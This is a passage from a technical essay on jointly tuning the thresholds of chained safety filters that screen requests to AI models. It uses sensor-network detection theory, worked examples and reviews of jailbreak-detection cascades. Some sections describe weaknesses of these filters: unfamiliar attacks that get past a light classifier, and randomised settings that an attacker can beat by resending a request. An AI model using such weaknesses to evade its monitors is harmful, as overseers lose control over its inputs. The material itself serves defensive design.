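A filter on its own would use L(t) = λ, without the extra factor. If the second filter has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the factor for the first filter is about 10 in a block-if-any chain and about 1/900 in a cascade. The first filter should therefore require about ten times as much evidence to flag an item in a block-if-any chain as it would alone, and about 1/900 as much in a cascade.

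Under these equations, each filter should act as if the other had already given the one verdict that leaves the decision open. In a block-if-any chain, that verdict is a clearance, which is evidence that the item is harmless. In a cascade, it is a flag, which is evidence of harm. The filter adds this evidence to its own score and compares the total with λ. So in both arrangements, if one filter is loosened, the other should become stricter.

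Blankenbecler and Kantor (1987), in *Distributed Detector Systems as a Problem in Optimization with Nonlinear Constraints*, minimise the same cost for a pair of detectors. In one of their models, harmless and harmful readings both follow exponential distributions, and the harmless one falls off faster. If it falls off twice as fast and λ is 1, their formulas give a lone detector 50% recall and a 25% false positive rate at its best threshold. In a block-if-any pair, each detector should flag less, with 36.6% recall and a 13.4% false positive rate. The pair has the same 25% false positive rate as the lone detector, but 59.8% recall.

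This assumes conditional independence. Without it, f₂ and m₂ in the first filter's condition have to be the second filter's error rates on items that score exactly t₁ at the first filter. Suppose the second filter misses 10% of harmful items overall but 30% of those near the first filter's threshold. The factor in a block-if-any chain then drops from about 10 to about 3, and the first filter should be less strict than the independent formula suggests.

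### Thresholds that neither filter can improve alone

The developer can solve the two conditions by fixing the second threshold and finding the best value for the first, then fixing the first and finding the best value for the second, and repeating until neither changes. The resulting pair is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no change to a single threshold can improve it. The best pair always has this property, but worse pairs can have it too.

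A small example, adapted from Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, shows how. Two filters form a block-if-any chain and give every item a score of 1, 2 or 3. At both filters, harmless items score 1 in 80% of cases and 2 in the other 20%. Harmful items get the three scores equally often from the first filter, while the second filter gives them a 1 in 20% of cases, a 2 in 45% and a 3 in 35%. Each filter can be loose and flag scores of 2 and 3, or strict and flag only a 3. Harmful and harmless items are equally common and mistakes on them equally costly, so the chain's cost is its overall error rate:

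| | Second filter loose | Second filter strict |
|---|---|---|
| First filter loose | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| First filter strict | 16.7% | 21.7% |

Suppose the developer starts with a loose first filter and a strict second one, which gives an error rate of 20.8%. Making the first filter strict raises the error rate to 21.7%, and making the second one loose raises it to 21.3%, so a developer who adjusts one filter at a time keeps the original settings. Swapping the two settings, so that the better filter is the loose one, would lower the error rate to 16.7%, but this requires changing both filters at once.

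The review *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) explains that these coupled conditions are, in general, necessary but not sufficient for optimality. If they have several solutions, the designer has to compute the expected loss for each and compare them. This is little work for two thresholds, since a computer can try every pair on a fine grid.

### A worked example with a 1% ceiling

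Suppose harmless items have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at two filters, A and B. Harmful items have the same spread, but their mean is 2 at A and 3 at B, so B is the better filter. The two scores are independent given whether the item is harmful, and the chain may flag 1% of harmless items. If only one filter is used, its threshold can be set at 2.33, where A catches 37.2% of harmful items and B catches 75.0%.

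In a block-if-any chain, the developer can't keep both thresholds, because together they would flag 1.99% of harmless items. Dividing the allowance equally gives each filter a false positive rate of about 0.5%. A then catches 28.3% and B catches 66.5%. The chain catches 75.9%, barely more than B alone would with the whole allowance. The best division gives A about 0.2% and B about 0.8%, and the chain then catches 77.6%.

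These thresholds satisfy the coupled conditions. At A's new threshold of 2.89, a score is 44 times as probable for a harmful item as for a harmless one. At B's threshold of 2.40, the ratio is 15. Dividing each ratio by the factor for the other filter gives the same λ, about 12.3. A needs a higher ratio because B catches most harms anyway. The stakes are small here because A adds at most 2.6 percentage points to what B catches alone, though the equal split loses 1.7 of those points.

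Setting thresholds separately can hurt the escalation cascade much more. If both filters keep their stand-alone thresholds, the cascade catches only 27.9% of harms and blocks 0.01% of harmless items, although the ceiling allows 1%. Few developers would tune a first stage this strictly. If A instead escalates 10% of harmless items, which gives it 76.4% recall, and B keeps its stand-alone threshold, the cascade catches 57.3% of harms and blocks 0.1% of harmless items, a tenth of what the ceiling allows.

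In stage-by-stage tuning, the developer can use the rest of the allowance by retuning B on the items that reach it. Because A has already cleared 90% of harmless items, B can flag 10% of the remaining ones. This raises B's recall to 95.7% and the cascade's to 73.1%. Setting both thresholds together gives the cascade a recall of 81.8%, with A escalating about 35% of harmless items and B flagging about 3% of those.

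| Harmless items that A escalates | Recall with B at its stand-alone threshold | Recall with B retuned to use the full 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.9% | 62.9% |
| 10% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 65.7% | 80.0% |
| 35% | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 73.3% | 80.9% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The middle column never exceeds 75.0%, the recall of B alone. If B keeps its stand-alone threshold, putting A in front of it can save computation but can only lower recall. The cascade beats B alone only if B's threshold is loosened to account for A's filtering and A escalates more than about 12% of harmless items.

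In the right-hand column, any escalation rate between 20% and 50% comes within two points of the best result, so the developer doesn't need to find the optimum precisely. The more damaging mistake is to set A's threshold on the wrong scale, as if there were no second filter. At the best setting, λ is about 9. With that λ and no second filter, A would flag 1.8% of harmless items. In the cascade it should flag 35%, because a flag from B will raise the odds of harm another thirtyfold before anyone sees a refusal.

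The two thresholds catch 57.3%, which is 24.5 points below the best pair under the allowed ceiling. Most of that loss comes from unused false positive allowance rather than a bad balance between the filters. The cascade uses only 0.1%, and the best pair under a ceiling that low would catch about 58%, only about a point more. A false positive rate far below a chain's ceiling therefore suggests that its filters were tuned separately.

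A ceiling also makes it easier to get stuck. At 73.1%, lowering either threshold would break the ceiling and raising either would lose recall, so no single change helps. The same is true of every pair in the right-hand column. Adjusting the thresholds in turn gets further if the developer replaces the ceiling with a penalty on false positives, weighted by λ. With λ at 9 and A starting at 10%, the best setting for B flags 6% of the harmless items it receives instead of 10%. Because B now flags fewer, the best setting for A rises to escalating 23%. The next two rounds take A to 30% and 33%, and it settles close to 35%, where the chain's false positive rate is almost exactly 1%.

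Replacing the ceiling with a fixed penalty doesn't always work. A single filter has a smooth ROC curve, but the curve of a chain's best settings can have dents, and no penalty leads to a point inside a dent. Viswanathan and Varshney report that an early method for designing sensor networks under a ceiling could give wrong answers for this reason. When there are dents, the designer has to search directly among settings that sit at the ceiling.

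### Results from sensor networks

Engineers worked out most of this theory for radar and other sensors that couldn't send all their data to one place, so each sent a short message, often just yes or no. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended classical detection theory to such systems by treating the sensors as a team with a common cost. In the two-sensor version that Viswanathan and Varshney describe, each sensor makes its own decision and the cost depends on both decisions. Each sensor's best rule is to compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold that depends on the other sensor's error rates.

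*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* notes that Tenney and Sandell didn't consider how to combine the sensors' verdicts. This doesn't matter for a chain whose combining rule is already fixed, such as blocking on any flag. In *Optimal Detection and Performance of Distributed Sensor Systems*, Reibman and Nolte (1987) made the combining rule part of the problem and derived coupled equations for the sensors and the fusion centre, which combines the sensors' verdicts. They computed ROC curves for detecting a known signal in non-Gaussian noise and compared the globally optimal system with two suboptimal ones.

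Reibman and Nolte's *Detection Performance of Two-Sensor Distributed Systems for Normal Local ROCs* (1987) also studies a setting much closer to the example with A and B. It compares two sensors in series with two sensors that report to a fusion centre, using ROC curves that come from normal distributions.

In these serial networks, which engineers call tandem networks, the second sensor always runs and makes the final decision from its own reading and the first sensor's decision. Its best rule has two thresholds, a lower one for use after a flag and a higher one for use after a clearance. A block-if-any chain can't choose the lower threshold, because it blocks every item the first filter flags, regardless of the second filter's result. An escalation cascade can't choose the higher one, because it never runs the second filter on items the first one cleared.

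The restriction has a measurable price in the example. If B runs on every item and uses a threshold of 1.54 after a flag from A and 2.66 after a clearance, the pair catches 86.1% of harms at the same 1% false positive rate, against 81.8% for the best cascade. A flags about 11% of harmless items in this arrangement. If A keeps its stand-alone 1% threshold, the best that B can do is 82.2%, so setting thresholds one at a time loses performance here as well. (Passing on A's score instead of its verdict, and adding the two scores with more weight on B's, would reach 90%.)

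The tandem network runs B on everything, while the cascade runs it on about a third of traffic. The classic results on sensors account for errors and, at most, message size, but not for the resources used to run the second sensor. The coupled conditions still hold for a cascade that stops early, because it makes the same decisions as a tandem network whose second threshold is infinitely high whenever the first sensor clears an item. Claims about which network is best don't carry over as easily. Viswanathan and Varshney give a proof that the best tandem network of two sensors is at least as good as the best pair that reports to a fusion centre. The proof requires a second sensor that can overrule a clearance, which a cascade lacks.

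In *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions*, Tarighati and Jaldén (2014) tune the sensors of a tandem network one at a time, each time to minimize the error rate of the network's final decision. This guarantees only a local optimum, and they warn that the starting point and the order of tuning may affect the result.

In *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection*, Akofor (2026) studies two sensors in tandem, each of which keeps taking readings while the evidence lies between a lower and an upper threshold. The second sensor's thresholds depend on the first one's message. In the simplified case that Akofor computes, the first sensor takes one reading and reports yes, no or undecided, which makes eight thresholds in all. The permitted error rates are enough to fix the thresholds when sensors pool their readings, but not in the tandem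 network, so Akofor minimises an upper bound on the expected number of readings over all eight thresholds together.

Each sensor can stop collecting readings early, but the cascade itself doesn't stop early, because the second sensor still makes every final decision. The closest safety filter would be an output filter that rescores an answer at every token, although Akofor assumes independent readings and successive scores of the same answer are far from independent.

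### Identical filters and overlapping mistakes

Tsitsiklis showed that two equally good filters can work better with different thresholds. In his example, which uses the ordinary error rate, both sensors behave like the first filter in the three-score example. Two strict sensors have an error rate of 22.2%, two loose ones 23.6%, and one of each 21.1%. Tenney and Sandell had already published a similar example, but their cost function favoured different thresholds because it heavily penalised cases in which both sensors made the same mistake.

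The loss from equal thresholds in his example is only about one percentage point. He also proved that with yes-or-no messages, the disadvantage of equal thresholds disappears as the number of sensors grows, at least in how fast errors decline with each added sensor. Equal thresholds also make the error rate easier to compute, since N sensors require adding up only N + 1 cases, while different thresholds can require adding up 2ᴺ combinations of verdicts. Safety chains rarely have enough filters for this to matter.

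Giving sensors the same threshold is much safer than giving each the threshold that would suit it alone. Tsitsiklis considered a large group of sensors with a limit on false alarms. Each sensor reported whichever explanation made its own reading more probable, which is a sensible rule for a single sensor with no such limit. He constructed a case in which the group's missed-detection rate falls more slowly than it could as sensors are added, by a factor that can be arbitrarily large. A group tuned this way could need ten or a thousand times as many sensors to match a well-tuned one.

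The same thing happens when the two steps do different jobs. *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation* (Reinhard and Zoubir, 2026) discusses radar systems that first detect a target and then estimate its position. Even if each step is optimal by itself, the combination may not be. A good joint design makes the detector slightly worse to improve the position estimates.

Nearly all these results require conditional independence, an assumption that is poorly supported for safety filters. Yang found correlations of around 0.4 between the misses of language-model judges. When sensors' readings depend on each other, comparing each sensor's own likelihood ratio with a threshold may no longer be the best rule. Tsitsiklis cites a proof that finding the best rules is then NP-hard even for two sensors, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of possible readings grows.

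The hard problem is searching through every possible rule, including strange ones that flag middling scores and let high ones through. A developer who only wants to set two thresholds has an easier problem, because they can measure the result of each pair on labelled data, whether or not the filters are independent. If the filters are dependent, however, the developer can't calculate the best pair from two separately measured ROC curves.

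### Where separate tuning loses nothing

A limit on computation can remove the conflict between the filters. Suppose the developer of the A-and-B cascade has enough compute to run B on only 10% of traffic. Raising the escalation rate increases the best achievable recall until the rate reaches about 35%, so A should escalate the full 10%. B should then use the whole false positive allowance on the traffic it receives. Stage-by-stage tuning does this and reaches 73.1% recall, the highest possible within the two limits. With a cap of 20%, it would reach 80.0%, also the highest possible.

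This case is probably common, since most developers build a cascade because the second filter takes a lot of computation. The argument holds only if the cap is lower than the escalation rate the developer would choose if computation were unlimited, and if the developer retunes B after fixing A. Stand-alone tuning still gives 57.3% under a cap.

Thresholds are also easy to set separately when the filters look for different harms. Suppose a block-if-any chain has one filter for chemical weapons and one for cyberattacks, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the cyberattack filter flags chemical-weapons requests no more often than harmless ones, it misses 99.9% of them, and the factor (1 − f₂)/m₂ that it contributes to the other filter's condition is 1. If the developer has decided how many false positives it will accept to catch one more harmful request, each filter can keep the threshold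 it would have alone, using the base rate of its own kind of harm. If the chain instead has a ceiling on its total false positive rate, someone still has to divide that total between the filters.

Tuning stage by stage can also be optimal in a tandem network. Tarighati and Jaldén describe a result by Peter Swaszek for sensors that receive a signal of +a or −a, equally likely, in Gaussian noise. If each sensor minimises its own error rate, given the verdict it receives, the whole network satisfies the conditions for the best design. For a signal of ±1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the first sensor uses a threshold of 0, as it would alone, and is wrong 15.9% of the time. The second uses −0.83 or +0.83, depending on the first one's verdict, and lowers the error rate to 9.7%.

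The result depends on both signals being equally common, both mistakes being equally bad, and every sensor being equally good. Safety filters have none of these properties. In the tandem version of the A-and-B example, leaving A at its stand-alone threshold lowered performance by almost four points.

Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992) proved in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* that if two sensors have conditionally independent Gaussian readings, using the same decision rule at both loses no performance. The same is true in the example with A and B if the developer replaces A with a second copy of B. Under the 1% ceiling, equal thresholds are then best in both arrangements, and catch almost 89% of harms in a block-if-any chain and 91.6% in a cascade. But the shared threshold isn't the one that either filter would use alone. In the cascade, each copy of B has to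 flag 10% of the harmless items it receives. If both kept their stand-alone 1% thresholds, the cascade would catch 56.2% of harms.

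## Finding thresholds together from data

In the example, the best thresholds for filters A and B were calculated from score distributions that were known exactly. A real developer instead has a few thousand labelled items, perhaps only a few hundred of them harmful, and has to use them to estimate how each pair of thresholds would perform.

### Searching the validation data directly

The simplest method is to try every pair of thresholds. The developer runs both filters on validation data, which are labelled items not used to train the filters, and saves the scores. For each pair, a program counts the harmful items the chain would have caught, the harmless items it would have blocked and the items that would have reached the second filter. The program discards every pair that exceeds a ceiling and, from the rest, keeps the pair with the highest recall.

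This sweep doesn't require the filters to be independent or their scores to follow a particular distribution, because it counts what the chain would have done with real items. The heavier filter has to score every validation item once, including those the first filter would clear, but trying another pair of thresholds then takes almost no compute. With 100 candidate thresholds per filter, two filters have 10,000 combinations and five have ten billion, so longer chains need a search method that doesn't try every combination.

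One shortcut is to adjust one threshold at a time, so that a round for five filters takes 500 trials. Le and Jones (2017), in *Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications*, describe an algorithm by Chen and colleagues that adjusts a cascade this way, refitting each classifier's weights and threshold in turn until the loss stops falling. They note that the number of rounds has no known limit. The algorithm can also stop at a setting that would improve only if two thresholds changed at once, so it makes sense to run it from several starting points.

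Another shortcut is to assume conditional independence. The filters' rates then multiply, so the developer needs only each filter's own ROC curve. According to Le and Jones, Luo used this assumption in 2005 for a gradient search, which adjusts all the thresholds in small steps to raise recall under a ceiling on false positives. In the cascade of A and B, suppose each filter flags 10% of the harmless items it receives. Making A flag 1% more of them (10.1%) raises recall by about 0.23% of its value, while making B flag 1% fewer lowers it by only about 0.05%. The search therefore loosens A and tightens B until the two effects are equal. It finds a local optimum, which may not be the best one, and Luo's version does not account for computation.

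When computation is limited too, the best thresholds may not reach every limit. Le and Jones describe a two-stage design by Jun and Jones that limits both energy use and false alarms. Its method for finding the best thresholds works only when they reach both limits. They are guaranteed to do so if the second stage also uses the first stage's measurements. Running such a second stage on more items never makes the results worse, because it still has all the information the first stage had.

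### Working backwards from score distributions

Le and Jones replace the search with a dynamic program, a method that solves the last decision and then works back to the first. Its inputs are estimates of how each filter's scores are distributed on harmful and harmless items. It tracks one number, the probability π that an item is harmful given its scores so far.

As before, c is the cost of a missed harm and k the cost of a needless refusal. At the last filter, clearing the item has an expected cost of c·π and flagging it k(1 − π), so the chain should flag when π is at least k/(k + c). At any earlier filter, the choice is between clearing the item and running the next filter:

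V(π) = min( c·π, μD + expected V at the next filter ).

V is the lowest expected loss from that point on, D is the computation the next filter uses, and μ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how much each unit of computation adds to the loss. The threshold is the value of π at which running the next filter becomes the option with the lower expected loss. The developer raises μ until the chain's average computation fits the budget.

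Suppose a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1, a missed harm as 1,000, and running the second filter on an item as 0.01. The second filter has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. If an item has probability π of being harmful given the first filter's result, clearing it has an expected loss of 1,000π. Escalating it has an expected loss of 0.01 for the computation, 100π for harms the second filter would miss, and about 0.001 for false positives. Escalation is better once π exceeds about 1 in 82,000. If computation were ten times as expensive, the threshold would be about 1 in 8,900.

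The same penalties can justify blocking an item without a second check, as the Gemini chain does above its upper threshold. Once π passes about 1%, the second filter's misses would carry a larger penalty than a refusal, so the chain should block immediately. Le and Jones allow only early clearances. They prove that early blocking adds nothing if the early scores are too unreliable ever to raise π to the level that would justify it.

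The method finds the global optimum for the scores it models in one backward pass, so computation grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with the number of filters. But how good that optimum is in practice depends on how accurate the model is. Le and Jones write that they don't assume independence between stages, yet their formula for π multiplies the odds by each new score's own likelihood ratio, which is correct only if the scores are conditionally independent. They allow for errors in the estimated distributions by capping how far an early score can move π, but they set the size of this allowance by hand.

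Their test case was a sensor that listens for the calls of an endangered bird, the golden-cheeked warbler. A first stage measures loudness, a second measures energy in the bird's frequency bands, and a third compares the sound with a template. Running all three would take about 82 millijoules for each fraction of a second of sound, nearly all of it in the last stage. With optimised thresholds, the average in their simulation was 44. (The ninefold saving that they report comes from letting a second application reuse the first one's measurements.)

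A developer can avoid assuming independence by fitting a model of how the filters' scores vary together. For two filters, the model might be a joint normal distribution for harmful items and another for harmless ones, each with two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. A program can then calculate the chain's recall, false positive rate and escalation rate at any thresholds, and adjust the thresholds smoothly. Zellinger and Thomson applied this idea to cascades of language models in 2025.

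Fitting a normal curve to the scores could reduce the amount of data the developer needs. Suppose a single filter has a target false positive rate of 1%. If the scores really are normal, a threshold set from the fitted mean and standard deviation is as precise as one set by counting false positives among almost four times as many harmless items. This is because every score helps to fit the curve, while the direct count depends only on the few highest scores.

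If the fitted shape is wrong, though, more data won't correct it. Suppose harmless scores follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution but has more extreme values. If a developer fits a normal distribution and uses it to set a threshold for 1% false positives, the actual rate would be 1.5%. A threshold set for 0.1% would give 0.5%. Safety filters work at such low rates, so a developer who uses a fitted model should still check the final false positive rate by counting how many harmless inputs are flagged.

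### Tuning the Gemini chain

Kramár and colleagues tuned the thresholds of their Gemini chain by direct search, using a weighted error. The weights are 5 for the share of attacks missed, 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, and only 2 for the false positive rate on hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

These weights apply to rates, so they don't mean that one refusal is ten times as bad as one missed attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 50 on refusals and 5 on missed attacks make one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 needless refusals. If one request in a million is an attack, the figure is about 100,000.

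Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it because the probes were missing too many attacks. For the probe design they selected, the new weight cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false positives on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The probe's overall error was lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM that takes the uncertain cases, under the old weights (0.88% against 1.32%), but higher under the new ones (2.64% against 2.04%). Kramár and colleagues also tried firm ceilings on false positives, but found the resulting jumps in the score confusing.

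They compared two ways of choosing which requests go to Flash. The simpler one sends every request whose probe score is within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. The other sets the band's lower and upper thresholds freely. A symmetric band is unlikely to be best when errors on one side are worse than errors on the other.

With 10,000 validation items there are about 50 million possible pairs of thresholds, but the program doesn't have to try them all. It sorts the items by probe score and starts by sending everything to Flash. It then calculates separately how the error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring items and if it blocked the highest-scoring ones. These two changes add up, so the program can repeatedly choose whichever option adds the least error per Flash call avoided.

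This works because Flash returns a verdict and has no threshold to adjust. Both thresholds belong to the probe, and they affect each other only through the total number of calls. In the cascade of A and B, by contrast, loosening one filter changes the best threshold for the other. A second filter that returned a score would cause the same problem here.

Some points on the resulting curve of cost against error require choosing at random between two settings for each request. Suppose one setting sends 2% of requests to Flash with an error of 2.4%, and another sends 6% with an error of 2.0%. Using each for a random half of requests sends 4% to Flash with an error of 2.2%. A developer could use this to match a fixed budget exactly. But if an attack gets past one setting and not the other, someone who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Kramár and colleagues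 mention this risk, and prove that randomisation is never needed to reach the lowest error.

They report that a cascade of the probe and Flash has a lower test error than Flash alone and uses roughly one fiftieth of the inference computation. The exact saving is hard to check because they give the share of requests sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all requests needed the same computation, either share would require more than a fiftieth of the computation for running Flash on everything. The claim could still be right if the requests sent to Flash are shorter than average, or if it refers to a different setting that also has a lower error than Flash alone. Prompt length could make a large difference, since some test prompts contain nearly a million tokens.

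The evidence for lower error is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Kramár and colleagues warn that the 95% confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The intervals for the probes measure how much the result would change with another 100 training runs, while the interval for Flash measures sampling error in the test set. To combine these intervals, the team approximated the cascade's error as an average of the probe's and Flash's errors, weighted by their shares of traffic. This approximation ignores that Flash gets the requests where the probe is most likely to be wrong, which is why a cascade can beat both.

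The team also plotted the cascade's results by sweeping thresholds on the test data, which makes the best setting look somewhat better than it is. They considered this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. The bias probably has little effect on the compute saving, but even a small bias matters when the differences in error lie within the confidence intervals.

### A band set by hand

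Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, reports a less favourable result for a small language model built for cybersecurity. The model can score a request in about 8 milliseconds without generating text, or it can write a verdict. The cascade starts with the quick score and generates a written verdict when the score is between 0.3 and 0.7. Mayoral-Vilches tested it on 2,000 jailbreaks and 210 harmless prompts that resemble them.

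| | Recall | False positive rate | Requests that need a written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick score, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | None |
| Quick score, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | None |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% | About 34% |
| Written verdict alone | 96.6% | 14.3% | All |

An earlier comparison tested the cascade on all 2,210 requests but the written verdict, which had a recall of 96.7%, on only 510 of them. Mayoral-Vilches then ran both on the same 510. The cascade caught 279 of 300 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 32 of 210 harmless prompts, while the written verdict caught 289 and wrongly flagged 30. The difference of two false positives could easily be chance. The difference in recall is more convincing because it also appears on the full set, where the written verdict caught 43 more jailbreaks.

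The thresholds partly explain the poor result. Outside the band, the cascade blocks anything that scores above 0.2. It therefore immediately blocks a request that scores 0.25, but gives one that scores 0.6 a second check that may clear it. Judging from the table, about 20 harmless prompts scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and these make up roughly two thirds of the cascade's 31 false positives.

The written verdicts barely improved on the quick score either. The cascade used about 750 of them, but the quick score alone, with a threshold of 0.2, would have flagged everything the cascade flagged, plus about 3 more harmless prompts and 22 more jailbreaks.

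This shows that a cascade can cost more than its first filter and perform about the same. Joint tuning might still work, since nobody searched for the best thresholds. Changing the cutoff outside the band from 0.2 to 0.3 would give about 88% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a large improvement if false positives are weighted 50 and misses 5, as in the Gemini study. Under those weights, the quick score alone at 0.3 would also beat both the original cascade and the written verdict. The written verdict is better than that quick score only if one percentage point of recall is worth at least about as much as one percentage point of false positives.

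The comparison also doesn't show whether the Gemini result is right. Both steps in CTO use the same network, which may make their mistakes more alike than those of the probe and Flash, which are separate models. The tests differ too, and a false positive rate of 14% on prompts chosen to look dangerous is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary traffic.

Mayoral-Vilches did use validation data to choose the thresholds for three other tasks, maximizing the average of recall and the share of harmless items cleared. For finding faults in code, the cascade scored 90.2%, compared with 84.1% for the quick scores and 88.8% for the written verdicts. On phishing emails, it scored 92.9%, only 0.4 points above the quick scores, but used just 8 written verdicts per 1,000 emails. For risky actions by AI agents, it scored 75.4%, between 73.7% for the quick scores and 77.4% for the written verdicts, though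 with 236 test cases all three could be equally good. Even well-chosen thresholds therefore gave small gains. The cascade did best where the two steps were about equally accurate but made different mistakes.

### When the search fits noise

A search over many settings tends to choose one whose recall on the validation data is too high by chance. Suppose ten settings all have a true recall of 80%, and each is tested on a different set of 100 harmful items. The standard error is 4 percentage points, and the best of the ten will appear to have a recall of about 86%. In a real search, the settings are tested on the same items, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller, but it grows with the number of thresholds.

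Besides producing an exaggerated estimate, the search may pick a worse setting. In the example with A and B, B alone catches 75.0% of harms, while a cascade in which A escalates 20% of harmless items catches 80.0%. With 50 harmful validation items, B alone would match or beat this cascade in validation more than a quarter of the time, even if the developer knew the false positive rates exactly. With 500, that would happen about 1% of the time.

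A developer with 50 harmful items might therefore do better to fix A's escalation rate at 20% in advance and tune only B. This rule scores 1.8 points below the best pair, but it can't select the 75.0% setting by accident. A joint search becomes worthwhile once there are enough harmful items to detect a difference that small. If two settings disagree on a tenth of harmful items, a 1.8-point difference is twice its standard error at about 1,200 harmful items.

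Ceilings on false positives need extra care, because a search for the highest recall will usually choose a setting right at the limit. Suppose the ceiling is 0.1% and the developer sets a threshold so that exactly 10 of 10,000 harmless items score above it. The true false positive rate will exceed the ceiling more often than not. To be 95% confident of staying below the ceiling, the developer can allow only four items above the threshold. Trying many pairs of thresholds weakens this guarantee, so the developer should confirm the chosen pair on harmless items that the search didn't use.

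Kramár and colleagues' experiments show how much selecting the best run can make a result look better than it is. They trained each of ten probe variants 100 times from different random starting points. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss reduced the test loss by an average of about 0.008, compared with the median run. Choosing the run with the lowest test loss would have made the reduction look like 0.021. For one variant, choosing by validation loss made the test loss worse. An automated search over about 2,500 probe designs had a similar problem. They believe much of its early progress came from lucky runs. Its designs also improved less on test data than the search results had suggested.

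These were choices among trained probes, and a search over two thresholds can't fit noise as easily. But the validation data can also be unrepresentative. According to Kramár and colleagues' list of datasets, only two of the nine error rates in their test were available for choosing thresholds, those on short ordinary prompts and short attacks. They took the test data from different sources so that thresholds suited only to the validation data would do badly.

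Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, show that a threshold can seem unimportant until the attacks change. Their chain starts with fixed text patterns, followed by a light classifier based on word frequencies. Requests that this classifier scores within a set margin of 0.5 go to a small neural network. The researchers compared margins of 0.05 and 0.15 using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

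The wider margin raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 on attacks from sources absent from training, but only from 0.911 to 0.912 on attacks like those in the training data. A developer who tested only on familiar attacks would probably choose the narrower margin, which is slightly faster. Part of the gain on unfamiliar sources could come from flagging more prompts of every kind, since 97% of that test set was malicious and the neural network alone wrongly flagged about 41 of the set's 100 harmless prompts.

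Widening the margin could recover only some of the missed attacks, because the light classifier confidently labelled 72% of the new attacks as harmless. Those attacks fell outside even the wider margin and never reached the neural network. On a separate task, detecting toxic comments, the 0.15 margin escalated 99.5% of items because the classifier's best decision threshold there was far from 0.5.

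Majhi and colleagues also lost far more from the text patterns at the front of their chain, which have no threshold. On familiar attacks, the light classifier scored 0.968 by itself but only 0.909 with the patterns in front of it. Adding the neural network at the end raised this only to 0.911, because just 1.9% of requests reached it. Searching over the escalation margin alone could not have revealed this problem, so a developer also has to test the chain with each filter removed.

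## Passing scores on instead of yes-or-no verdicts

Even a chain with the best thresholds wastes evidence, because each filter reduces its score to a yes or a no. In the best block-if-any chain of filters A and B under the 1% ceiling, A's threshold is 2.89 and B's is 2.40, so an item that scores 2.3 at both filters gets through. Yet a harmful item is about 13.5 times as likely as a harmless one to score 2.3 at A, and 11 times as likely at B. Since the two scores are independent, the ratios multiply, and a harmful item is almost 150 times as likely as a harmless one to score 2.3 at both.

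Another item scores 2.9 at A and 0 at B. The chain blocks it, even though this pair of scores is twice as probable for a harmless item as for a harmful one.

### Adding log likelihood ratios

A chain avoids both mistakes if its filters pass on their scores and a single threshold applies to the combined evidence. Neyman and Pearson proved that, at a given false positive rate, no rule catches more harmful items than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Under conditional independence, the likelihood ratio of a pair of scores is the product of the separate ratios, so its logarithm is a sum:

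log L(x, y) = log L_A(x) + log L_B(y).

*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* uses this sum to combine reports from independent sensors.

When harmless scores are normal with mean 0, harmful ones have mean d, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the log likelihood ratio of a score s is d·s − d²/2. That gives 2x − 2 for A's score x and 3y − 4.5 for B's score y. The constants only shift the threshold, so the best rule adds the two and blocks an item when 2x + 3y is at least 8.39, which 1% of harmless items reach. It blocks the first item above, which has a total of 11.5, and passes the second, which has a total of 5.8.

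This rule catches 90.0% of harmful items, compared with 77.6% for the best block-if-any thresholds and 81.8% for the best cascade. The exact weights matter little here, since adding the two scores with equal weights would still catch 88.7%.

Passing scores on requires both filters to run on every item. A block-if-any chain already runs both on nearly everything, so the gain requires almost no extra computation. A cascade would lose its saving in computation.

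### Adding scores inside a cascade

A compromise is to use A to select which items B receives, as in an ordinary cascade, but apply the final threshold to the weighted sum instead of B's score alone. The table compares the two versions, both at a 1% false positive rate.

| Harmless items that A escalates | Recall when B's score decides | Recall when the weighted sum decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.1% | 74.2% |
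| 20% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| 35% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 80.9% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

In the middle column, escalating more than about 35% of items to B lowers recall, because the chain discards A's score once an item reaches B. In the right-hand column, the chain still uses A's score, so running B on more items only helps.

The gain from passing scores on almost disappears at low escalation rates. When A escalates 10% of harmless items, it clears 23.6% of harmful ones, and the final stage can't recover them. Even when A escalates 35% of harmless items, an item that scores 0.3 at A falls just below the threshold and gets through. If B had run and given it a 4, the two scores together would have been nearly 450 times as probable for a harmful item as for a harmless one. A developer who can escalate only a small share of traffic should therefore look for a better first filter before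 working on how to combine the scores.

### When the scores overlap

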